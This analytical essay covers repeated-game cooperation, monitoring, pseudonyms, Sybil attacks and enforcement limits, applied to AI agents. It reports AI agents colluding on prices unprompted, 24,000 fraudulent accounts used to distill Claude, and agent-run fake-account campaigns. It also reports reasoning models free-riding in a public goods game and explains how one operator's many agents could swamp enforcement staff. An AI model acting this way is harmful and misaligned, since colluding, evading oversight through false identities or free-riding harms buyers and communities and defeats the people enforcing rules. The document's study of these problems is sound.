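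When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one agent warned the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Every rival can see every price cut on such a board, so a seller who undercuts can expect them to respond in the next round.

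The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because identical sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost these prices were. Anthropic also didn't vary how quickly the sellers could respond, so the experiment can't show how much speed contributed. But the experiment shows that AI agents can find this kind of cooperation without anyone asking them to. It harms buyers, who would be better off if it unravelled.

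### How often a group must detect defectors

Outside the laboratory, someone usually has to discover a defection before anyone can respond. We can work out how often this must happen for cooperation to last by letting payoffs flow continuously instead of in rounds. Mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 1 a year, and participants discount the future at a rate of r a year, so cooperating forever is worth 1/r.

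A defector gets 1 + g a year until the group detects it, and 0 from then on. Suppose detections arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that the defector is still undetected after t years is e^(−λt), and discounting multiplies a payoff at that date by e^(−rt). Adding up these payoffs over all future dates gives the value of defecting:

(1 + g)/(r + λ).

Cooperation holds when 1/r is at least this large. Multiplying out gives r + λ ≥ r(1 + g), or

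λ ≥ rg.

This is what the earlier condition on the detection probability p becomes when rounds are very short.

Now suppose faster technology multiplies every payoff by k. Cooperation is worth k/r and defection is worth k(1 + g)/(r + λ), so k cancels when we compare them. A market that does a thousand times as much business a year therefore needs no more detections a year than before. The chance of catching any single defection can fall to a thousandth of what it was without undermining cooperation, because the gain from each defection, relative to what the defector stands to lose, falls by the same factor.

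When acting takes less effort, however, often only the gain from defecting grows. An honest diner still needs only one restaurant table a night, while an agent that books every table in town and resells them might make a thousand times what a person with a telephone could. If the gain grows k-fold, the condition becomes λ ≥ rkg, so the detection rate must also grow k-fold. With r = 0.05, g = 2 and k = 1, λ must be at least 0.1, or one detection every ten years. With k = 1,000, the group needs 100 detections a year, or one every three or four days.

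A fixed delay gives almost the same answer. If the group responds exactly T years after a defection starts, cooperation holds as long as T is at most ln(1 + 1/g)/r. This limit is about eight years when g = 2 but less than four days when g = 2,000. An organisation that takes months to change a policy is quick enough in the first case but far too slow in the second.

If software checks every act, the rate of detection can rise automatically with the rate of defection. When each defection is as likely to be caught as before, a thousand times as many defections lead to a thousand times as many detections, and the condition is no harder to meet. This does not hold if a fixed number of inspectors do the checking.

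False alarms make the condition stricter. If the group also wrongly punishes cooperators at an average rate of f a year, cooperation is worth only 1/(r + f), and the condition becomes

λ ≥ rg + (1 + g)f.

One false alarm every 20 years raises the required rate from 0.1 to 0.25 a year when g = 2, and from 100 to 200 when g = 2,000. Even participants who care about the future as much as the present need λ to be at least (1 + g)f. For a gain of 2,000, the monitoring has to flag a defector about 2,000 times as often as a cooperator, which is difficult for any system that relies on noisy evidence.

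### Acting often on noisy signals

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that under perfect monitoring, when everyone sees everything, it has the same effect if participants become more patient, change their actions more often or receive reports sooner. When monitoring is imperfect, these three changes have to be treated separately, and acting more often can make cooperation harder.

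Their argument depends on whether the events that partners observe are good news or bad news. Suppose two partners win a contract about once a month when both work hard, and once every two months when one slacks. Their only threat is to dissolve the partnership after a round without a contract. If they decide how hard to work once a month, the chance of a round without a contract is 37% when both work and 61% when one slacks. Slacking makes such a round 1.65 times as likely, so by the reasoning about false alarms, even extremely patient partners can deter a gain of at most 0.65. If they decide every day, the chances are 96.7% and 98.3%. The ratio falls to 1.017, so the threat can deter a gain of at most 0.017.

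Bad news is more useful. If a machine breaks down twice as often when someone slacks, a breakdown remains about twice as likely in a round with slacking as in one without, however short the round is. The threat of dissolving the partnership after a breakdown can then still deter slacking if the gain from it is at most 1.

Many signals, such as market prices and the load on a server, fluctuate continuously rather than arriving as separate events. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) study two firms that see only a noisy price, which depends on their total output. They prove that if the noise is continuous and the firms can respond quickly enough, no collusion is possible.

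Suppose a group of firms will stop colluding for good if the average price in any round falls below some limit. Suppose also that cheating for a month lowers the monthly average by two standard deviations of its noise, and that the discount rate is 1% a month. The average is noisier over a shorter round, so the same cheating is harder to detect.

| Time between output decisions | Effect of cheating, in standard deviations | Largest gain (g) that any limit can deter |
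|---|---|---|
| A year | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 23 |
| A month | 2.0 | 19 |
| A day | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| An hour | 0.07 | 0.3 |

If firms make decisions yearly, cheating is obvious, but the cheater profits for a year before anyone can respond. Hourly decisions would allow an almost immediate response, but a limit high enough to deter cheating would set off false alarms so often that little collusion would survive. An intermediate interval works best. As rounds become shorter than that, the largest gain from cheating that the threat of punishment can deter falls to zero.

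Firms that act every hour can't easily ignore the hourly figures and judge only the monthly average, because they would see the average taking shape. If prices were high in the first half of the month, the average would be unlikely to trigger a price war, so each firm could safely overproduce in the second half. If prices were low, each would hope that the other would cut back to prevent a price war. Knowing this, both would overproduce from the start. The assistants at the shared service face the same problem if they watch its load from second to second and can change their behaviour at any time.

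### Testing the theory with noisy prices

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had 96 people in Tilburg play in pairs, each person acting as a firm. Each firm produced either 3 or 4 units and saw only the market price. An extra unit lowered the price by 1, and random shocks to the price had a standard deviation of 1.3. Players could change their output every period, every second period or every third, depending on the version. The experimenters chose the numbers so that collusion was an equilibrium only when players could change output every second period.

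Players chose the lower output 24.7% of the time when they could change it every period, 25.4% when they could change it every second period and 20.5% when they could change it every third. These differences aren't statistically significant. As players gained experience over seven repeated games, collusion declined significantly in the fastest and slowest versions but not in the middle one. People seemed to respond at first to the obvious advantage of speed, and the harm from reacting to noise took longer to show.

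In *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (2019), the same three economists report that players who could talk before each game colluded more often, and significantly more at the intermediate speed than at the other two. Without communication, collusion was uncommon at every speed, and speed had no significant effect. The theory therefore seems more accurate for people who have agreed to collude than for people still working out each other's intentions. AI agents with a private channel, like those in Anthropic's experiment, would be closer to the first group.

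### Signals that identify the defector

Punishment can hurt everyone, as a price war does, or only move money between participants, as a fine paid to the others does. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions*, show that when two players act frequently, information that arrives through sudden events can support both kinds of punishment, but information that arrives with continuous noise can support only transfers. Their 2007 result adds that even transfers fail if the signal depends only on the total of the players' actions, because nobody can tell who should pay whom.

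Frequent action does much less damage to cooperation when each player's actions produce a separate signal. In *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) derive a general limit on how strong a temptation repeated play can overcome. The limit depends on how detectable defection is relative to the discount rate per round. Halving the length of a round halves both the evidence it provides and the discount rate per round, so in their example with a separate signal for each player, the limit doesn't depend on how often the players act. They attribute the difference from the 1991 result to the earlier model, which had one shared signal and considered only arrangements that treat all players alike.

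The makers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into the problem. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that the lysine cartel first tried to fix a target price. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was in fact overproducing, but one of its executives replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that sold more than its allotment would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

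## Cheap identities and the loss of reputation

The lysine cartel could hold each company to its monthly figures because a company that oversold couldn't return the next month under a new identity. Reputation extends the threat of punishment to strangers. If a participant's record follows it, people it has never dealt with can refuse to cooperate with it, so it has a lot to lose by defecting even if it meets each partner only once. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an online seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

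A bad record doesn't deter anyone who can drop it. Friedman and Resnick also retell a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found out and expelled her, she turned up in other groups with new stories. Such deceptions can also hurt honest newcomers. After a similar case in a group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

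### Why newcomers pay dues

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs that change every round. Both g (the gain from defecting) and l (the loss from cooperating with a defector) are 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and newcomers replace them. A player therefore stays for another round with probability 1 − α, which serves as the discount factor δ. Everyone can look up the history of play under each name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free, and nobody can tell that player from a real newcomer.

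If names were permanent, cooperation would be easy to sustain. Players could cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and an offender could make amends by cooperating for one round while its partner defects. This lowers the offender's payoff for that round by 2, from 1 to −1, while the original defection raised it by only 1. The punishment deters defection as long as players have at least an even chance of staying for another round.

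When players can freely change names, a defector can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Changing names wouldn't help if the whole population stopped cooperating forever after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. A milder rule would treat newcomers badly only after a round in which somebody defected, but in a large population that is nearly every round. If each of 1,000 players defects by mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no defections.

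The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick do this with "dues", meaning that newcomers cooperate with veterans in good standing, who sometimes defect against them. A public random signal determines the rounds in which veterans may defect, and the players set the odds of such a round just high enough to deter cheating.

If α = 0.05, players stay for 20 rounds on average. A veteran who cheats gains 1 and, with probability 0.95, returns in the next round as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues in that round, the cheat loses 2 compared with keeping its old name if it meets a veteran, and 1 if it meets a newcomer, from whom it could have collected dues. The average loss is 1.95. To offset the gain from cheating, veterans therefore have to collect dues in about 54% of rounds, which is the fraction q that solves 0.95 × 1.95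 × q = 1.

Each time a veteran collects from a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the population loses 1. If a share α of players is new each round, the total loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield. The loss is 2.6% when 5% of players are new and 11% when 20% are, so it is greatest in open online groups with high turnover.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. In a large population, one player's defection hardly affects how newcomers fare in the next round, so a cheat who returns under a new identity can expect to be treated like any other newcomer. Veterans must therefore do enough better than newcomers, on average, to make a clean record worth keeping. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans.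 Having newcomers start with small stakes wastes more, because nobody receives what they give up. In online trading of Magic cards, for instance, a trader without a reputation had to send cards first and trust the veteran to reciprocate.

In this model, a player who drops a bad record loses its good entries too. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who can erase single entries, as restaurants do when they bribe customers to remove bad reviews. Other players see the entries that remain, but not how many deals the player has made. Pei proves that players who expect to stay long enough will then almost never cooperate, however patient they are. A player can always keep its current standing by erasing the latest entry, so it has a reason to cooperate only while doing so improves its standing, and it defects every time once its standing can't improve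 further.

### How large an entry fee has to be

Newcomers could pay a fee instead of accepting bad treatment. Suppose each new name costs F. A participant who defects and returns under a new name gains g in this round and pays F in the next, which is worth δF today. Defecting doesn't pay if δF is at least g, so the smallest sufficient fee is

F = g/δ.

The fee, g/δ, is about 0.53 when g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. The dues in Friedman and Resnick's model amount to the same fee. A returning cheat does worse than a veteran by 1.95 × 0.54, or about 1.05, which is g/δ when g = 1.

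The formula assumes that a defector exploits one partner before the others flag its name. If it can exploit v partners in that time, it gains vg, and the fee becomes

F = vg/δ.

An agent that completes a deal with a new partner every 3.6 seconds gets through 1,000 partners in an hour, so a group that takes an hour to flag a bad name would need a fee F of about 526. But membership is worth only 1/(1 − δ) = 20 to an honest participant with one partner per round. Once one name can exploit more than 38 partners, the fee needed to deter cheating exceeds what membership is worth to that participant. A group can keep the fee down by flagging defectors faster or by limiting how much a new name may do, as some open-source software projects do with new contributors.

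The group also has to charge a higher fee, vg/(δp), if it catches only a fraction p of defectors. An audit rate of 2.8% was enough to protect the shared online service earlier, but only because an assistant that lost access could never get it back. Here, at the same rate, deterring even a defector with one partner takes a fee of about 19, nearly the full value of membership.

A fee wastes less than dues, because the group can share the money among its members. But Friedman and Resnick point out that these payments might tempt people to stay after they have lost interest, and that people who stay only briefly won't get their money back. The group could give the money to charity instead, but then the fee excludes people who can't afford it. In one of their examples, members stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A fee large enough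 to stop the rich from cheating would feel like a loss of about 111 to the poor, who could gain at most 10 by joining.

Their other remedy is to offer each person a single name for each area of activity, such as one auction site or one family of support groups. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did. This restores the mild one-round punishment that works with permanent names, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first.

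The names don't have to reveal who anyone is. Friedman and Resnick compare the procedure to sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper. The applicant chooses a pseudonym, writes it on the letter, seals it and signs the envelope. An official checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show a signed pseudonym that the official has never seen. A cryptographic method called a blind signature does the same with electronic messages.

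### One operator posing as many

A cheat can also use many names at the same time. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined this problem in networks that protect data by keeping copies on several computers. The copies give no protection if all the computers belong to one attacker. Douceur shows that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can prevent such attacks only under unrealistic conditions.

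The network could, for example, require a solved computing puzzle for every identity. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can then pass as 1,000 members. The network must also test all identities at once, because otherwise one computer can pass the tests one after another for any number of identities. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

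Many names defeat any rule that counts participants:

- In a vote, an operator with 101 accounts outvotes 100 honest people.
- If 20 customers give a seller two stars out of five, 60 false five-star ratings raise the average to 4.25.
- If a service divides its capacity equally among 100 accounts, an operator who holds one of them and opens another 100 gets just over half.

All 101 accounts in the last example may keep within their individual limits, so audits of single accounts would find nothing wrong.

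Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million responses from Anthropic's model Claude to train their own models. Each account collected fewer than 700 responses on average. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, and one reselling service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of similar prompts.

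Even without an attack, the number of accounts may be a poor guide to the number of operators. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's exposed database listed only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register.

### What a false account costs

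Most large platforms text a code to the phone number of anyone who opens an account. Sellers keep banks of SIM cards, receive the codes and pass them on to customers, so the price of this service works as an entry fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index that tracks this price daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

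| Country | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

A fee of ten cents deters only people who expect to gain less than that from a false account. Working accounts can cost more than the prices in the table, because platforms reject many of the phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify false US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with numbers from one large seller and over 90% with numbers from another. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Governments can therefore raise the price of a false account considerably, though honest buyers of SIM cards have to meet the same requirements.

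Until recently, someone who bought 1,000 accounts also needed people to write the posts. AI agents can now do that work. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used agents to open accounts, write posts and coordinate activity with little human help. Such accounts are much harder to count. Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, reports that the platform X found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts, but this count doesn't show how many of them AI agents ran. People may also suspect bots too often. Texty's Ukrainian article *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026) describes an Indiana University study in which people overestimated how common bots are and tended to take their opponents for bots.

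### When communities begin to require accounts

Even a free account takes a minute or two to open, and that small effort can change who contributes. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis, mostly small sites written by fans and hobbyists, that suddenly began requiring an account to edit. They compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after, allowing for the trend on each wiki. The table shows their estimates for a typical wiki.

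| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributors with accounts | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that others later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |

Requiring accounts stopped most of the bad edits, but the typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. Contributors who already had accounts also made 37% fewer edits that others kept, although they didn't have to do anything new. Hill and Shaw think that edits by outsiders prompt regular contributors to make further improvements. However, 50 of the wikis gained good edits.

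Six to one may overstate the harm, since a single act of vandalism can do more damage than correcting a comma does good. The study also covers only the weeks around each change, and all the changes happened by 2012, when vandals mostly edited by hand. An AI agent can open an account with little effort from its operator, so the same rule would probably stop fewer bad contributions from agents today, while still discouraging people who only wanted to fix a typo.

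### Identifiers for people and for agents

Stronger checks are meant to establish that each account belongs to a different person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only trusted certification could eliminate false identities completely. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive for a large system, and the certifier also has to cancel lost and stolen identities. Proof-of-personhood systems are meant to be a cheaper way to show that each account holder is a distinct person, using biometric data or evidence of who knows whom.

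These methods don't work for AI agents. As *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an agent has no body to scan, and an operator can copy it at almost no cost. No current standard for registering agents guarantees that two agents are independent. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that even ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations, lists false identities as a security risk.

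One response is to identify the operator instead. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that every agent identifier should belong to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, with a cryptographic proof that the check took place. A legal entity seems the right unit for a shared quota. If Moltbook divided a resource equally among its 17,000 owners rather than its 1.5 million agents, an owner would gain nothing by registering another agent. But one person can own several companies, so a verified legal entity isn't necessarily a separate operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), another proposal for agent identifiers, lists both swarms of individually valid identities and owners who deny responsibility for their agents' actions as threats.

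*AgentValve* uses no central register and bases an agent's reputation on a network of trust between participants. An operator's false accounts can praise one another freely, but the trust that outsiders have placed in them is meant to limit how much others can lose to them.

The main objection to identity checks is that anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Véliz, in *Online Masquerade*, points out that it lets people express ideas that others might punish them for, although wrongdoers abuse the same protection. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support groups for people with AIDS, which couldn't function without anonymity. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, argues for credentials that prove someone's standing without publishing their name, much as blind signatures do. This answers part of the objection, but communities still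 have to decide how widely each pseudonym applies. If one pseudonym covers every auction site, a cheat can't escape a bad reputation by switching sites, but anyone can also link all of an honest person's purchases. Checks that depend on official documents also exclude people who don't have them.

Identity checks also create a market in verified accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts whose stock apparently includes some that have passed China's real-name check. Friedman and Resnick foresaw that a cheat might borrow other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend them. If enough people are willing, identity checks deter only cheating that gains less than the price of a borrowed identity.

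Permanent names also make wrongful accusations more serious, because an innocent person can't start again under a new name. This is a reason to keep punishments short, like the single bad round in Friedman and Resnick's model.

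## Punishment and the limits of enforcement capacity

Even with permanent names, a bad record hurts a defector only if someone acts on it. In the formulas so far, punishment is automatic once a group knows who defected. In practice, somebody has to investigate, impose the penalty and risk retaliation, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Punishing is therefore a contribution to a public good, and participants can leave it to someone else.

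### Who pays for punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran a game in which four people each have 20 tokens, and every token someone contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. A free rider who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44.

In a second stage, members see what each of the others contributed and can assign them punishment points. Each point removes 10% of the recipient's first-stage earnings. One point costs the punisher 1 token, but larger numbers cost more per point, so three points cost 4 tokens and ten cost 30.

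Three punishment points cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. A member who assigns all three points pays 4 tokens. If the free rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the other members gets 8 more tokens. The punisher therefore gains 4 tokens overall, while the two members who didn't punish gain 8 each, so everyone would rather let someone else punish. In the last round, punishment can't raise later contributions, so the punisher only loses tokens.

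How serious this is depends on the ratio of a punishment's effect to its cost. A free rider in this group gains 12 tokens, so a penalty has to take away at least 12 to deter free riding. If each token the punisher spends takes away e tokens, the penalty costs 12/e, and the 8 tokens the punisher gains in the next round cover that cost only if e is at least 1.5. In a group of a hundred with the same multiplier of 1.6, a free rider gains 19.7 tokens, but a reformed free rider's contribution returns only 0.32 to each member, so the ratio would have to be above 60 for the punisher to recover the cost.

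A lower ratio is enough if the free rider then cooperates for many rounds. Still, few people acting alone can inflict a loss sixty times as large as their own, though the administrator of an online service probably can, because they can suspend an account with one command.

### People punish anyway

If people cared only about money, the option to punish would make no difference to contributions. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, and because everyone knows which round is last, the same reasoning would rule out punishment in every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students, who each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, and others joined a new random group every round. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

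| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In two of the sessions with new groups, contributions held at around 12 tokens while punishment was possible. They dropped as soon as the experimenters removed it, and by the eighth round without it they had fallen to just under 2. In another session, which began without punishment, contributions fell to about 2 tokens, jumped in the first round with punishment and then climbed to 13.

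Among players who stayed in the same group, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Players punished others in proportion to how far their contributions fell below the average of the rest of the group. Someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut that person's earnings by about two thirds.

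Players without the option to punish normally saw only the group's total. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two further sessions in which players saw each member's contribution but still couldn't punish. Contributions were no higher, so information about individuals, which matters so much in the theory of large groups, had no effect here without the option to punish.

Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment in their experiments to anger at free riders, which makes a threat believable even when the punisher gains nothing by carrying it out. AI agents may not behave the same way. Each participant also had only three other group members to watch, so nobody ran out of time to punish them.

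### When violations outnumber investigations

A large group usually relies on enforcement staff who can handle only a limited number of cases. Suppose the staff learn of every violation but can investigate only 20 per round, chosen at random if there are more. Each violation earns the violator 1, and each investigation ends in a penalty of 10. If there are V violations and V is greater than 20, each has a 20/V chance of being investigated, so the average penalty per violation is 200/V.

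| Violations in a round | Chance of investigation | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 2 |
| 200 | 10% | 1 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.2 |

The tipping point is 200 violations, above which defection pays. If 190 of 1,000 participants defect, the average penalty is 1.05, slightly more than the gain of 1, so some of them stop. That raises the risk of punishment for the rest, and more stop. If 210 defect, the average penalty is 0.95, so others join in and the risk falls further. The same rules and staff can therefore lead to two stable outcomes, one in which almost no one defects and one in which almost everyone does.

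If each defector commits one violation, it takes 20% of 1,000 participants to produce 200 violations, but only 2% of 10,000. If each defector commits ten, 20 defectors are enough. The tipping point therefore gets closer as participants become more numerous or more active, even if nobody becomes less honest.

This reasoning comes from the study of crime. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, calls the problem "enforcement swamping" and illustrates it with 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. A lone offender is sure to get a ticket, but if everyone parks illegally, the average fine is only $3 and breaking the rule is cheaper. The tipping point is 300 illegally parked cars, where the average fine equals the $10 parking fee.

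Schrag and Scotchmer (1997) analysed self-reinforcing crime. Baker and Miceli (2024) argue that budget limits can make threats of punishment less credible. If people expect a lot of crime, they also expect the authorities to be unable to punish all of it. This can lead more people to commit crimes, which makes the expectation come true.

The example understates the staff's workload by assuming that every suspicion is correct. If 1% of 10,000 participants are wrongly suspected each round, those 100 cases also take up staff time, and the tipping point falls from 200 violations to 100. Anyone who can send the staff false reports with almost no effort can lower it further.

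The penalty of 10 is also a generous assumption, because a group can take 10 from a defector only if the defector has 10 to lose. If the group can do no more than close an account, and a new account costs 2, the penalty is 2 and the tipping point is 40 violations. If a new account costs less than 1, defection pays even when the staff investigates every case, so hiring more investigators cannot sustain cooperation.

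### Restoring order with the same staff

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman proposes that overloaded authorities stop treating all offenders equally. In the paper's example, two people, Al and Bob, can each comply with a rule at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one person a round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished and loses $7.50 on average, which is less than the cost of complying, so both break it.

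Now the authorities announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al complies, because he would be punished for breaking the rule whatever Bob does. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he complies too. The authorities end up punishing nobody and need no extra capacity.

The same method works for 1,000 defectors when the staff can run only 20 investigations. The staff can announce that it will investigate only the first 150 defectors on a list. Each then faces a 13% chance of a penalty of 10, or 1.33 on average, which is more than the gain from defecting. Once they comply, the staff needs few investigations to keep them compliant and can turn to the next 150, covering everyone in seven steps.

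A temporary increase in staff would also work. Slightly more than 100 investigations a round would deter all 1,000 at once, and 20 a round would be enough afterwards. Kleiman expects a short, overwhelming effort to work faster than a moderate one, because people notice sooner when punishment becomes certain than when the risk rises modestly.

Participants have to know they are on the list and believe the threat. Kleiman therefore recommends announcing the priorities in advance and warns against bluffing, since an empty threat makes the next one less credible. Police departments apply this idea in focused deterrence programmes, which depend on advertising the enforcement strategy and aiming it at particular people, according to the review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*. Kleiman cites the HOPE probation programme and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as signs that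 the principle can work in practice, though neither dealt with offenders whose numbers could grow overnight.

The first difficulty in applying this to AI agents is that they can easily create new identities. A defector near the top of the list can return under a new name at the bottom. Putting the newest accounts first would prevent this, but honest newcomers would then face the most scrutiny, much as newcomers are treated worse than established players in Friedman and Resnick's model.

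Coordination is a harder problem. Kleiman concedes that the commuters could overwhelm the attendant again by all parking illegally on the same day, but considers this unlikely "unless the commuters hold a meeting or form a conspiracy". A single operator can coordinate 1,000 agents without either. With a staff of 20, an operator who commits 100 violations gains 100 and loses 200 in penalties. If the operator commits 1,000 violations, the gain rises to 1,000 but the penalties stay at 200, because the staff can't investigate any more cases. The tipping point normally protects a group because no individual can cross it alone, but an operator with enough agents can.

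The staff can penalise the operator instead of the single violation. If tracing any one of the 1,000 violations leads to the suspension of all the operator's accounts, committing more of them raises the risk of suspension instead of diluting the penalty. But the staff has to know which accounts belong to the same operator, so its capacity to punish depends on identity checks, which are less reliable when accounts are easy to create.

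### Peers and specialised enforcers

When ordinary members do the punishing, a larger group has more capacity to punish, but each member has less reason to use it. Specialist enforcers avoid this problem only if something makes them punish. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky study what could make them do so. In their model, producers must give something up to cooperate, and enforcers must give something up to hurt a producer who doesn't. Enforcers benefit from the producers' cooperation but, like everyone else, would rather not make the sacrifice that punishing requires.

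In the best arrangement, the community disciplines the enforcers and the enforcers discipline the producers. If an enforcer fails to punish a defector, all producers stop cooperating, and the enforcer loses the benefits of their cooperation. If the enforcer does punish, everyone, including the defector, immediately resumes cooperating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when enforcers are effective enough, the community should not add its own punishment of defectors.

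Two punishments can deter less than one, because withdrawing cooperation from a defector also reduces the enforcer's gains from future cooperation. Suppose an enforcer gains 1 from each round of cooperation and has a discount factor of 0.95. Future cooperation is then worth 19, and the enforcer will give up as much as 19 to carry out a punishment that preserves it. If the community also stopped cooperating for ten rounds after every offence, future cooperation would be worth only 11.4, and the enforcer would give up no more than that.

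The same calculation shows that many violations at once can also defeat enforcement by making punishment not worthwhile, even if the enforcer has time to punish every offender. An enforcer who had to punish 20 offenders in one round, losing 1 unit of payoff for each, would do better to let cooperation collapse.

Where enforcers are less effective, the best arrangement combines their penalties with some community punishment. A defector might have to contribute more than usual for a round, or the others might exclude it for a while. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also think specialist enforcers help keep mistakes from spreading. If the community punishes by withdrawing cooperation, one accidental defection can set off a general collapse. With enforcers, a collapse requires a producer to make a mistake and an enforcer to make another in response.

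The historian Avner Greif compared two groups of medieval traders. The Maghribi traders policed one another, while their Genoese rivals relied on public institutions, which Greif argues became more efficient as trade expanded. This historical case fits the theory of large groups, though the model assumes that enforcers don't turn their powers on the people they protect.

### AI agents that can punish

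In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted for AI agents an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's public good. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from another member, and each token spent on a reward gave another member 1.

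The table shows results for six of the nine model settings. The last column gives the share of decisions in which an agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
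| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1 models often joined the group without sanctions and then contributed little or nothing. One o1-mini agent correctly explained that, with no mechanism to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The people in the earlier experiment faced the same temptation, but by the end 92.9% of them had moved to the group with sanctions.

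The title overstates the results. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always chose sanctions and never free-rode, although it contributed only about half its tokens. Two of the five reasoning settings were run only once. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show how often current models would free-ride.

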